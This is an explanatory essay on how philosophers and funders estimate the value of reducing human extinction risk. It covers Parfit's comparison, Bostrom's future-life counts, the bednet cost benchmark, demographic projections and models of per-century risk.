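# Estimating the value of reducing extinction risk: how the rough calculations work and how far they can be trusted

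## What the calculation compares and its simplest form

Human extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. To estimate the value of reducing this risk, philosophers, health economists and charitable funders put a number on both losses, multiply it by how much an action would reduce the probability of extinction, and divide by the action's cost. They then compare the result with other uses of the money, such as preventing smaller disasters or protecting children from malaria. The arithmetic is simple, but the answers differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because some inputs are enormous, others are tiny, and nobody knows any of them well.

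### Parfit's three outcomes

Most of these estimates use a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He described three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was "very much greater". Nick Bostrom quotes the passage in full in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

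The number of deaths supports the majority view. With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million. Parfit reverses the order because the Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If 80 million people survive, they can have descendants and rebuild, but if they die too, all later history is lost. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* makes explicit the premise that humanity could rebuild after the 99% war and probably would.

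Parfit's conclusion depends heavily on that premise, the recovery assumption. Suppose the survivors have a probability *r* of returning to the path humanity would otherwise have followed, and the future is so much larger than the present that only the future matters to the sum. The 99% war then removes a share 1 − *r* of the future's expected value, and killing the last 1% removes the remaining share *r*. Parfit's second step is the larger one only if *r* exceeds one half, and "very much" larger only if recovery is close to certain.

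The other premise is moral. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, so extra good lives add value whoever lives them and whenever. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, observes that the great badness of early extinction follows naturally from this view and much less clearly from its rivals. Person-affecting views, which tie the badness of an outcome to its effects on particular people, do not settle whether early extinction would be very bad. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering tend to imply that it would not be, and some writers hold that the harm humans do to other animals would make it a gain even on the total view. Beckstead, Singer and Wage write that if bringing a person into existence cannot be a benefit, extinction is bad only for people alive today and people who are going to exist anyway. That is still a loss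 of 8 billion lives, but it is no longer far greater than the loss in Parfit's first step.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans remain, nor any descendants who matter morally as humans do. The definition includes descendants because, as Greaves points out, our species could evolve into another without any loss of value. Extinction must also be premature to count as a catastrophe, since humanity will end at some point whatever anyone does. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that covers extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. Greaves's examples are a war or pandemic that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, a worldwide dictatorship that never ends, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can feed.

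A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity, here more than 10%, and may leave the long-term future intact. Nothing in the twentieth century came near that threshold. Bostrom notes that the two world wars and the 1918 influenza barely show on a graph of world population. The three categories need different evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply this principle to AI in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, because proof that a technology could cause severe disruption does not prove that it could kill everyone or permanently block recovery. Simple estimates tend to treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so the analyst does not have to value futures in which humanity survives with permanently damaged prospects.

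### From expected loss to cost per life

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with one chance in a hundred of paying $500 has an expected value of $5. For a disaster that may or may not occur, and that may be of any size if it does, the sum reduces to an identity:

*expected loss = probability that it happens × average loss if it happens*

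The British Astronomer Royal Martin Rees applied this calculation to asteroids when he told the *Guardian* in 2015 that the risk justified spending $1 billion a year. Boslough (2019) reconstructs the reasoning. An impact every few million years would kill a billion people, each life is worth several million dollars, and recovery would take a decade of world output at $100 trillion a year. With $3 million a life and one impact every four million years, the loss is $4,000 trillion, or exactly $1 billion a year. Boslough objects that people value losses such as lives, cities and ecosystems very differently, so the single figure hides a choice of values.

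The average loss in the identity is itself calculated from the probabilities and losses of different outcomes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, and if it happens, it has a 90% chance of killing a billion people and a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion. Counting only present deaths, the average loss is 1.7 billion and the expected loss is 17 million, with extinction accounting for a little under half. Now include one trillion future lives that only extinction would prevent. The expected loss rises to about a billion lives, and extinction accounts for 99% of it. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, describes two working rules that correspond to these two counts: minimise expected deaths, or protect humanity's long-term potential. Two funders who agree on every probability can therefore rank the same projects differently if they follow different rules.

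The simplest estimate of what risk reduction is worth applies the identity to extinction alone and adds a price:

*expected lives saved per dollar = lives at stake × absolute reduction in risk ÷ cost*

Bostrom's 2013 example supplies the first two factors. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, that makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. If some action lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸), it is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million, lives in expectation. Bostrom gives no cost, but if the action cost $1 billion, that would be $10 per expected life.

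Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ lives as the most conservative of his figures. Another, 10⁵² lives, assumes that future minds will run on computers. If that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he reports, cutting the risk by 10⁻²⁰ is still worth 10²⁰ lives. His stated inputs multiply to 10³⁰. This error of ten orders of magnitude doesn't change his conclusion, which suggests how far the number of future lives outweighs the other factors.

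The reduction in the formula must be absolute. An absolute reduction subtracts percentage points from a risk, while a relative reduction removes a fraction of it. A programme that lowers a risk from 20% to 18% cuts it by 10% in relative terms and by 2 points in absolute terms. The same 10% relative cut to a risk of 0.1% removes only 0.01 points. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the first programme is worth 2 × 10¹⁴ lives and the second 10¹², 200 times fewer, although both could be described as "cutting the risk by a tenth". To convert a relative reduction to an absolute one, the analyst multiplies it by the starting risk, so any error in the starting risk causes a proportional error in the answer.

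Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, notes that Bostrom's claim makes sense only if the cut in risk is absolute. He objects that the cut applies to the risk over the whole billion years, which obscures the very large cut it requires in the risk per century. A cut of 10⁻⁸ looks small against the 10–20% that Bostrom calls typical of estimates for this century. At a starting risk of 20%, it is one part in twenty million.

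### The malaria benchmark

To judge a price per life, writers on extinction risk usually compare it with the price of saving a life with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect sleeping children from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. They commonly quote $4,000 to $5,000 per life saved, and Thorstad uses $5,000. These figures come from GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities. In an explanation of its methods last updated in November 2025, GiveWell (2021) now estimates that nets cost $5,500 per life saved, averaged over the grants it made from 2022 to 2024 and rounded up to the nearest $500. One net costs about $6. Three other programmes that GiveWell recommends cost between $3,500 and $4,500 per life saved.

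The newest large grant costs less per death averted than the average. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) summarizes a $276 million grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which staff expect to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. Their best guess is that the grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's standard yardstick, and the middle half of their estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. So the benchmark is uncertain too, but by a factor of about four across that range.

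Two adjustments are worth making before dividing one figure by the other. The first is to use the cost of saving the next life instead of the average cost. GiveWell gives the example of a charity that spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst, at $5,000 a life, and its next $2 million elsewhere, at $8,000 a life. The average is about $6,700, but a late donor pays $8,000. The second is to account for the length of the lives, since those Bostrom counts last a hundred years each and a child saved from malaria has already lived part of hers. Thorstad converts the benchmark to roughly $100 per year of life, and says even this is generous to extinction work because it ignores any long-term good from saving children now.

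The formula also gives a break-even value, the smallest cut in extinction risk at which a project does as much good per dollar as bednets. If bednets save a life for $5,500 and only the 8 billion people now alive are at stake, a $1 billion project must lower the probability of extinction by about 0.0023 percentage points. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, it must lower it by only about 2 × 10⁻⁹ percentage points, more than a million times less. No one can measure an effect of either size, so the argument for the project depends on whether $1 billion could plausibly reduce the risk that much. The more future lives the calculation assumes, the smaller the required reduction and the harder it is to rule out.

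### Early calculations

Physicists were the first to face this problem. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million. When the physicist Adrian Kent looked into the remark decades later, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too large.

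In 1999 two groups of physicists assessed the fear that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create an exotic particle able to consume the Earth. One group concluded from the survival of stars that the probability over the machine's ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and called this bound safe. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, first circulated in 2000, Kent (2003) multiplied the bound by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious bound gave 60,000. These were upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk could well be zero. He argued that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, so the bound alone could not justify going ahead. The head of a panel on the safety of a similar machine at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication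 "absurd".

Kent then asked what bound would be acceptable. British rules for nuclear waste tolerated at most a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing about five people. Scaling that to the whole population gives a limit on yearly extinction risk well below 10⁻¹⁵. He then included future generations, assuming 10 billion people for a billion years, which gave 10¹⁷ lives and a limit of 10⁻²² a year. He called this last step crude and controversial, and he did not claim that the public shared his view of future lives. He also partly accepted the objection that the calculation leaves out the benefits of the research, including some small chance of a discovery that saves many future lives.

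*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) does the same kind of multiplication on a larger scale. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, our local supercluster of galaxies could hold about 10²³ people, so every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than 10¹³ lives. Bostrom still concluded that a utilitarian should maximise the probability that settlement ever happens. If the settled era would last a billion years, one extra percentage point of probability is worth ten million years of it, more than any programme to speed up technology could gain.

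The American judge Richard Posner put a money value on extinction in 2004. The health economist Jason Matheny (2007) introduced the form of the calculation that funders now use in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an extinction-level asteroid impact, counting the value of all future human lives as the benefit. He suggested that health economists may have neglected the subject because extinction seemed impossible, inevitable or beyond anyone's control. Newberry, in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, later revised the estimate with newer data on the risk and assessed searches that astronomers had carried out instead of a hypothetical programme. Thorstad reports that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that such searches in the 1980s and 1990s cost fourteen cents per life saved, about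 one forty-thousandth of the cost of saving a life with bednets.

A figure like that depends on four inputs. The first is the size and quality of the future that extinction would remove. The second is how the risk changes over time, which determines how much of that future would arrive even if the action succeeded. The third is how much a given sum of money can reduce the risk. The fourth is severity, meaning how many people a catastrophe kills and whether the survivors recover.

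## How many future lives, and how good they would be

Bostrom reached 10¹⁶ future lives by assuming one duration for humanity and one population size. Later estimates cover several possible futures and weight each by the analyst's credence in it, meaning how probable the analyst thinks it is. The expected number of future lives is the sum of this product over all the scenarios:

*credence × duration in centuries × lives per century*

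*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021; now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Oxford University Press, 2025) uses this method to support the view that our effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives an example based on a single scenario. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives per century, that scenario alone contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁴ expected lives.

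### Six scenarios

Estimates of how long humanity will last depend on the comparison used. Homo sapiens has existed for over 200,000 years, and researchers infer from this that humanity would last at least another 87,000 years in expectation if natural hazards were the only threat. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average. Greaves and MacAskill think these figures are too low for a species that has technology and lives almost everywhere, so they also consider the time between mass extinctions (30 to 100 million years) and the billion years for which Earth is expected to remain habitable. The highest of these benchmarks is more than ten thousand times the lowest. None of them accounts for the dangers humanity creates for itself, which Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge could make the future much shorter.

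To estimate lives per century, they start from a 2019 UN projection that the population will plateau at around 11 billion and from studies of how many people the Earth could support, most of which give more than 5 billion. They then consider two developments that would remove the Earth's limits. The first is space settlement. The Solar System offers over two billion times the solar power now available to us, and the Milky Way has well over 250 million rocky planets at a habitable distance from their stars. The second is digital minds, conscious computer programs that matter morally as humans do. These minds could travel between stars more easily than bodies can and turn energy into conscious life more efficiently.

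Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from Newberry, who paired a best guess of duration with a cautious estimate of how many lives each region could support.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lifespan of a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
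| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The estimate in the last row is 10³¹ times the one in the first. Longer duration accounts for only seven of those 31 orders of magnitude, and larger populations account for the other 24.

### Why the largest scenario controls the average

Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% credence in there being no future people only halves the expected number. But suppose the baseline is ten billion lives per century for a million years. A 1% credence in a trillion lives per century for 100 million years would then multiply the expected number by about 100. This asymmetry arises because the expected number can't fall below zero but has no comparable upper limit.

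Someone might be 50% confident that there will be no future people, 49.99% confident in the Earth scenario in the first row of the table, and 0.01% confident that biological humans will settle the Milky Way. The expected number of future lives is then about 10³², even though this person thinks the most likely number is zero. The Milky Way scenario contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10³⁶ = 10³² lives to the total and the Earth scenario contributes about 5 × 10¹³, so leaving out the Earth scenario would change the total by less than one part in 10¹⁸.

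The Milky Way scenario adds more to the expected number of future lives than the 10¹⁴ lives on Earth unless we give it a probability below 10⁻²². For comparison, the chance of winning a one-in-a-hundred-million lottery twice in a row is 10⁻¹⁶, which is a million times higher.

Greaves and MacAskill believe that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, and they also test their argument with two smaller figures.

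| Estimate | Expected future lives | Credences that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | One in a thousand for the Solar System, or one in a trillion for the Milky Way (both without digital minds) |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | One in a billion for the Solar System, and zero for digital minds or wider settlement |
| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | Earth only, for a million years, and zero for anything larger |

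Their main estimate is low by their own method, since the 0.01% credence above gives a figure a hundred million times larger. They say higher numbers would make little difference to their argument.

One objection is that these calculations depend entirely on tiny credences in speculative scenarios. Greaves and MacAskill say they are sympathetic to it, but they offer two replies. First, they argue that near-certainty against space settlement or digital minds would be overconfident, since there is no known scientific obstacle to either. They ask readers whether they would be as surprised to learn that civilisation had spread from Earth across many solar systems as they would be to win the lottery. Second, they repeat the calculation with the smaller estimates. On the restricted estimate, their examples of asteroid detection and pandemic prevention no longer do more good per dollar than bednets.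 Only their example of work on AI risk still does, and its inputs are their own judgements.

The lottery comparison is a good reason not to put the chance of *some* settlement at 10⁻²². It gives much less support to the figure of 10³⁶ lives, which also requires settlers to fill the galaxy's habitable planets and stay for ten trillion years. Even a small constant risk of extinction per century would make surviving that long almost impossible, as the next section shows. Whether anyone should act on very small probabilities is a separate dispute in decision theory.

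### Populations that do not fill the space available

Thorstad objects to the lives-per-century figures because they are carrying capacities, the numbers of people that regions could support, and demographers don't expect populations to stay at capacity. For most of history the food supply limited human numbers. But since industrialisation, people have had far fewer children than they could feed, and norms, values and social structures now influence family size more than resources do.

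The distinction matters even in a very optimistic future. Thorstad uses a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity starts to settle the stars within a thousand years and then spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Tarsney compares a project that makes extinction less likely with one of equal cost that yields 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. The extinction project is the better choice if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then changes only the speed of expansion, supposing that settlers need a thousand years to fill a new planet before many of them want to leave, and that the next star is five light-years away. Expansion slows to half a percent of the speed of light, so the settled volume at any date is 8,000 times smaller. The extinction project is now the better choice only if the risk is below about 0.145%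 per century.

On Earth, there may not even be ten billion lives per century. That would take 100 million births a year, fewer than the 140 million or so in 2022, but births are falling. A population replaces itself when women have slightly more than two children on average, because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some children die before adulthood. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) suppose that the world follows the UN's central projection to 2100 and every country then converges on 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020. They calculate that fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far, and that by 2350 there would be only 20 million births a year.

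The total is finite because each generation is a fixed fraction of the one before. At 1.66 births per woman, that fraction is about 0.81 (1.66 ÷ 2.05). If 4 billion people are born in one generation, they and all their descendants total 4 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 21 billion. The full projection gives somewhat more because fertility doesn't fall that far until after 2100. Most of these births come early, so the eventual rate matters little. At 1.8 births per woman, 23% of all human lives would still be to come, compared with 14% at 1.0.

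MacAskill's popular book *What We Owe the Future* represents every ten billion future people with one stick figure. His assumption of ten billion people on Earth for 500 million years would need five million figures, while Geruso and Spears's projection would need three. As Geruso and Spears note, MacAskill describes what could happen, whereas they describe what would happen if present birth rates continued.

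### How firm the demographic evidence is

Forecasts have moved towards an earlier decline. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from around 30% a decade earlier. It projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and 10.2 billion in 2100. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. They put replacement at about 2.20 births per woman worldwide (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*) and expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. Of the 236 country-specific trends they examined, 219 are downward and none has levelled off.

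Delayed childbearing does not explain the fall. Postponing births lowers the birth rate in a given year even if women eventually have as many children. But *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?*, a review of the field, reports that completed fertility, the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, is low too.

The most extreme projection comes from Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*. They found that the ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 fell by 7.5% between 2019 and 2024, and assumed it would keep falling by the same percentage every five years. World population then drops to 2.8 billion in 2124, and the last person dies by 2394. This result depends on the assumed decline in the ratio. Twenty falls of 7.5% would leave it at 21% of its starting value by 2124, which corresponds to roughly half a child per woman worldwide.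 South Korea, which has one of the lowest rates today, is at around 0.8. Geruso and Spears make a much weaker assumption, that fertility stays constant at a level that is already common, and even they don't expect their arithmetic to hold all the way to the last couple.

Geruso and Spears report a forecast by other demographers that gives a 90% chance of fertility staying below replacement until 2300, which leaves a 10% chance of recovery. If recovery brings back ten billion lives per century for a million years, the expected number of lives is 10¹³, only ten times below the restricted estimate. If the population instead settles at one billion because recovery came late, the expected number is 10¹². The second case deserves serious weight, since Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) find in *Long-term population projections* that any stable long-run population depends on when fertility begins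 to rise again. The expected number would fall to tens of billions only if the chance of ever returning to ten billion lives per century were below about one in three thousand.

The evidence against recovery is strong for the coming centuries. Geruso and Spears find no case of a low-fertility population returning to replacement level and staying there. Some writers expect religious or traditional groups with many children to make up a growing share of humanity. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, that children only partly inherit their parents' norms, and that such groups would need many centuries to become a large share. Others hope that technology will make children easier to raise, but he points out that fertility fell even as washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours arrived. His point about timing matters less for the scenarios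 in the table, the shortest of which lasts ten thousand centuries. On that scale, a process that takes a thousand years has ample time to work, although norms could also change many times.

In *depopulation and longtermism*, an outline of the chapter he and Spears published in 2025, Geruso stresses that a world of a few hundred million people might lose its future even without a huge disaster. Depopulation would then both reduce the number of lives at stake and raise the risk to them. But we can't infer much from birth rates about the number of digital minds, because digital minds don't need parents. Thorstad sets them aside partly because their numbers might follow quite different rules. Anyone who gives them more than a negligible probability will still get an enormous average number of future lives.

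### Quality as a separate factor

On the total view, the value of the future is the number of lives multiplied by their average welfare. Most estimates assume that the average is comfortably positive and then ignore it. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell give quality its own factor in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which they wrote for a research organisation that studies the long-term future. Their model is

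*value of the future ≈ S × F*

S, for Surviving, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without being locked into a future worth almost nothing. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. MacAskill and Trammell leave out survival in later centuries because they assume that nobody can affect it today, so it would multiply the value of every option by the same factor.

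They suggest S = 80% and F = 10%, which makes the future worth 0.08. Removing all the risk raises S to 100% and the value to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible raises F to 100% and the value to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. The second gain is 36 times the first. In general the ratio is

*[S ÷ (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) ÷ F]*

which is 4 × 9 here. With S at 95% and F at 5% it is 361, and with S at 99% and F at 1% it is 9,801. With S at 65% and F at 50% it is only 1.9. MacAskill adds in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk entirely.

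The factor of 36 measures room for improvement, so it depends on how good the best feasible future is assumed to be. If that future were ten times better than MacAskill and Trammell thought, F would fall from 10% to 1% and the factor would rise to 396. But the likely futures would be no worse than before, and no project would achieve any more.

A funder needs to know how far a given effort can move S or F, and MacAskill and Trammell say that their case probably fails here if it fails at all. Most people want to stay alive, so a warning about a pandemic can appeal to that desire, but few people care how humanity uses distant galaxies. A single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, but rules for space or for the rights of digital minds need wide agreement. Some of these questions will also arise so late that today's work may be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell reply that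 work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens looked just as hopeless a decade ago, and that research and new organisations made it practical. They guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two differences roughly cancel.

Since they put the difference in scale at around 100, multiplying their numbers gives Flourishing an advantage of about 100 times. They conclude only that it is at least comparable to Surviving. MacAskill writes that tractability is the reason he isn't confident it ranks higher. Their caution seems right, because a 100-fold error in the guess about tractability would erase the advantage.

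### Which worlds a successful rescue saves

Multiplying S by F also assumes that the two are unrelated. MacAskill and Trammell argue that a world that comes close to extinction is probably badly run. They imagine two equally likely states of the world. In the well-run state, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, F is still 10% and the risk is still 20%.

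Suppose an action prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The probability that the world is badly run is then 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%, so its expected flourishing is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Reducing the risk is therefore worth about a fifth of what the simple average implied. On these numbers, removing all the risk gains only 0.0038, and the factor of 36 becomes 185.

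This correction depends on how strongly danger is linked to bad government. An asteroid is as likely to strike a well-run world as a badly run one, so the correction should be small for asteroids and larger for war or engineered pathogens. The authors also describe a case in which the link runs the other way. If software can in principle get far more ability out of the same computers, AI takeover is more likely, but a future that avoids it could also be much richer. They think the first effect is stronger but acknowledge that this is debatable.

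### Replacement by other species or aliens

If humans died out, another civilisation might replace them. MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would develop civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that remain, and put about even odds on aliens settling our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. A 50% chance of a successor that did as well as humanity would halve the expected value lost to extinction, which is a small correction compared with the others in this section. The chance of a successor also depends on what caused the extinction. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave other species free to evolve, but an AI system that killed humanity and then spread through space could block any successor.

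Aliens also affect F, because they would otherwise have used some of the resources that humanity would use. Suppose that without humanity, aliens would use half of those resources, and use them as well as humanity would. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the two civilisations would split the resources both wanted, so humanity's expected contribution falls from 10% to 7.5% of the old best case. The new best case is 97.5% of the old one, so F becomes 7.5/97.5, or 7.7%.

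### Futures that are bad on balance

Greaves and MacAskill assume that future people will on average have significantly positive welfare, and MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. If average welfare is negative, preventing extinction does harm, and the harm grows with the number of lives. An estimate of 10²⁴ future lives would then count as strongly against preventing extinction as it would otherwise count in favor of it.

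Optimists observe that people often create happiness for its own sake but rarely create suffering for its own sake, and that growing wealth and knowledge give people more power to get what they want. Pessimists answer that suffering is mostly a by-product. Farmed animals, for example, suffer even though farmers do not raise them in order to hurt them. A large future might also not be free. Greaves and MacAskill describe a dictator who hands control to an AI system with the same goals, which then settles the stars and maintains a vast workforce. The workers' welfare would depend on what the dictator wanted.

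The largest scenarios determine whether the expected value is positive or negative, as well as its size. Suppose someone gives a 0.01% credence to a Milky Way full of good lives and 0.001% to one full of equally bad lives. The expected value is then equivalent to 9 × 10³¹ good lives. If the two credences were swapped, it would be equivalent to the same number of bad lives. Including a million good years on Earth would barely change either result. The sign depends on which of two tiny credences is larger, and no one has good evidence about that.

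The same problem affects the two-state example above. Suppose the badly run world scores −3% instead of 1%, meaning its people's lives are on balance slightly worse than nothing. Average flourishing across the two states is still positive, at 8%. But a rescued world is badly run 95% of the time, so its expected flourishing is 0.95 × (−3%) + 0.05 × 19% = −1.9%. With these risks, averting extinction does harm on average if the badly run world scores below −1%.

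## Extinction risk that recurs every century

Estimates such as Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives assume that humanity has to avoid extinction only once. But a civilisation that survives this century can still die out in the next, or in any of the ten million centuries in a billion years. If the danger keeps returning, removing it for one century saves much less than the whole future.

### Period risk and cumulative risk

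Period risk is the probability of extinction within one stretch of time, here a century, given survival until then. Cumulative risk is the probability of extinction at some point over many such stretches. If the period risk *r* is the same in every century, then

*cumulative risk over N centuries = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ*

A risk of 1% per century adds up to 63% over 100 centuries and to more than 99.99% over 1,000.

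Thorstad uses this formula to work out what Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ in the risk over a billion years would require. After such a cut, humanity must have at least a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving all ten million centuries. If the risk per century is a constant *r*, that chance is (1 − *r*) raised to the power of ten million, which is at least 10⁻⁸ only if *r* is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ or lower (Thorstad gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶). Common estimates of this century's risk are around 100,000 times higher. Thorstad adds that people alive today may be able to lower the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but have little influence over the risk a million centuries from now.

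The argument holds only if the risk is constant. Suppose this century's risk is 20% and, if humanity survives the century, there is a 1.25% chance that the risk falls almost to zero for good. Humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is then 80% × 1.25%, or 1%. An action can raise that chance by 10⁻⁸ by lowering this century's risk by only 0.00008 percentage points. So the same cut in cumulative risk can require an enormous or a minute cut in this century's risk, depending on what happens to the risk later.

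### The simple model

The philosopher Toby Ord devised a small model of this problem. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, developed it (he now publishes as Thomas Adamczewski), and Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, built on both. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*. The extinction risk, *r*, is the same in every century. Nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving the first two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

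*V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r*

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*, as much as four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*. At 1%, half of the future's value comes in the next 69 centuries.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* of itself and leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of getting through the century by *f* × *r*. A world that gets through has this century's value plus the whole expected future after it, and v + v(1 − r)/r simplifies to v/r. The action is therefore worth

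*f × r × v/r = fv*

The result is the same at every level of risk. If *r* is 20%, a 10% relative cut removes two percentage points of risk to a world worth 5*v*, so it is worth 0.1*v*. If *r* is 0.2%, the same relative cut removes only 0.02 percentage points, but the world is worth 500*v*, so the cut is again worth 0.1*v*. Sittler reports Ord's explanation that when the risk is high, there isn't much future to save, and when it is low, there isn't much risk to remove.

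Even eliminating this century's risk would therefore gain no more than *v*. Thorstad concludes that a project with a tiny chance of preventing extinction may do less good than lifting several people out of poverty. But *v* is still large. With ten billion lives per century, a 1% relative cut in this century's risk is worth 100 million lives. At the bednet price of $5,500 per life, that would justify spending up to $550 billion. The simple model removes the astronomical figures, but whether extinction work still does more good than buying bednets depends on how much a given sum can cut the risk.

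The result changes if the action removes a fixed number of percentage points. An absolute cut of *f* is worth

*fv/r*

so one percentage point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%. Someone who believes the risk is ten times higher must value the same absolute cut ten times less. Many people expect the opposite, because high estimates of the risk usually serve as a reason to work on it. Thorstad gives the name "existential risk pessimism" to the view that the risk this century is very high, around 20%, and argues that it weakens the case for reducing the risk. This formula overstates the advantage of a low starting risk, though, since the last few points of a risk are probably harder to remove than the first few. That is why Ord and Sittler preferred relative cuts.

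An action might also reduce the risk in later centuries. Eliminating the risk for the next *N* centuries is worth *N* × *v* in this model, so institutions that lasted 500 years and worked perfectly would gain five centuries of value. If an action cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every century for ever, it would be worth

*[f ÷ (1 − f)] × v/r*

If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of *v*, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45*v*. Ord thinks some measures could have lasting effects. He suggests that experience with nuclear arms control may help with later weapons, research on extinction risk may help later generations set priorities, and stable institutions could deal with new dangers as they arise. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will have successors millions of years from now.

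### Centuries that grow in value

Later centuries may be worth more than this one because more people live in them, or live better. Thorstad therefore lets the value of a century grow with the number of centuries that have passed. In the linear version, the tenth century is worth 10*v*, in the quadratic version it is worth 100*v*, and in the cubic version 1,000*v*. A relative cut of *f* in this century's risk is then worth:

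- linear growth: *fv/r*
- quadratic growth: *fv(2 − r)/r²*
- cubic growth: *fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³*

Here is what a 10% relative cut is worth, in multiples of *v*.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 × 10⁶ |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 7.5 × 10⁷ | 7.5 × 10¹⁰ |

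Growth raises every figure, but it raises those on the right far more. At a constant 20% risk, few worlds survive long enough to reach the valuable centuries, so even with quadratic growth the cut is worth less than five centuries like the present one. Raising the constant risk from 0.2% to 20% divides the value of the cut by 100 under linear growth, by about 11,000 under quadratic growth and by more than a million under cubic growth. Whether the risk stays high therefore matters more to someone who expects a vast future.

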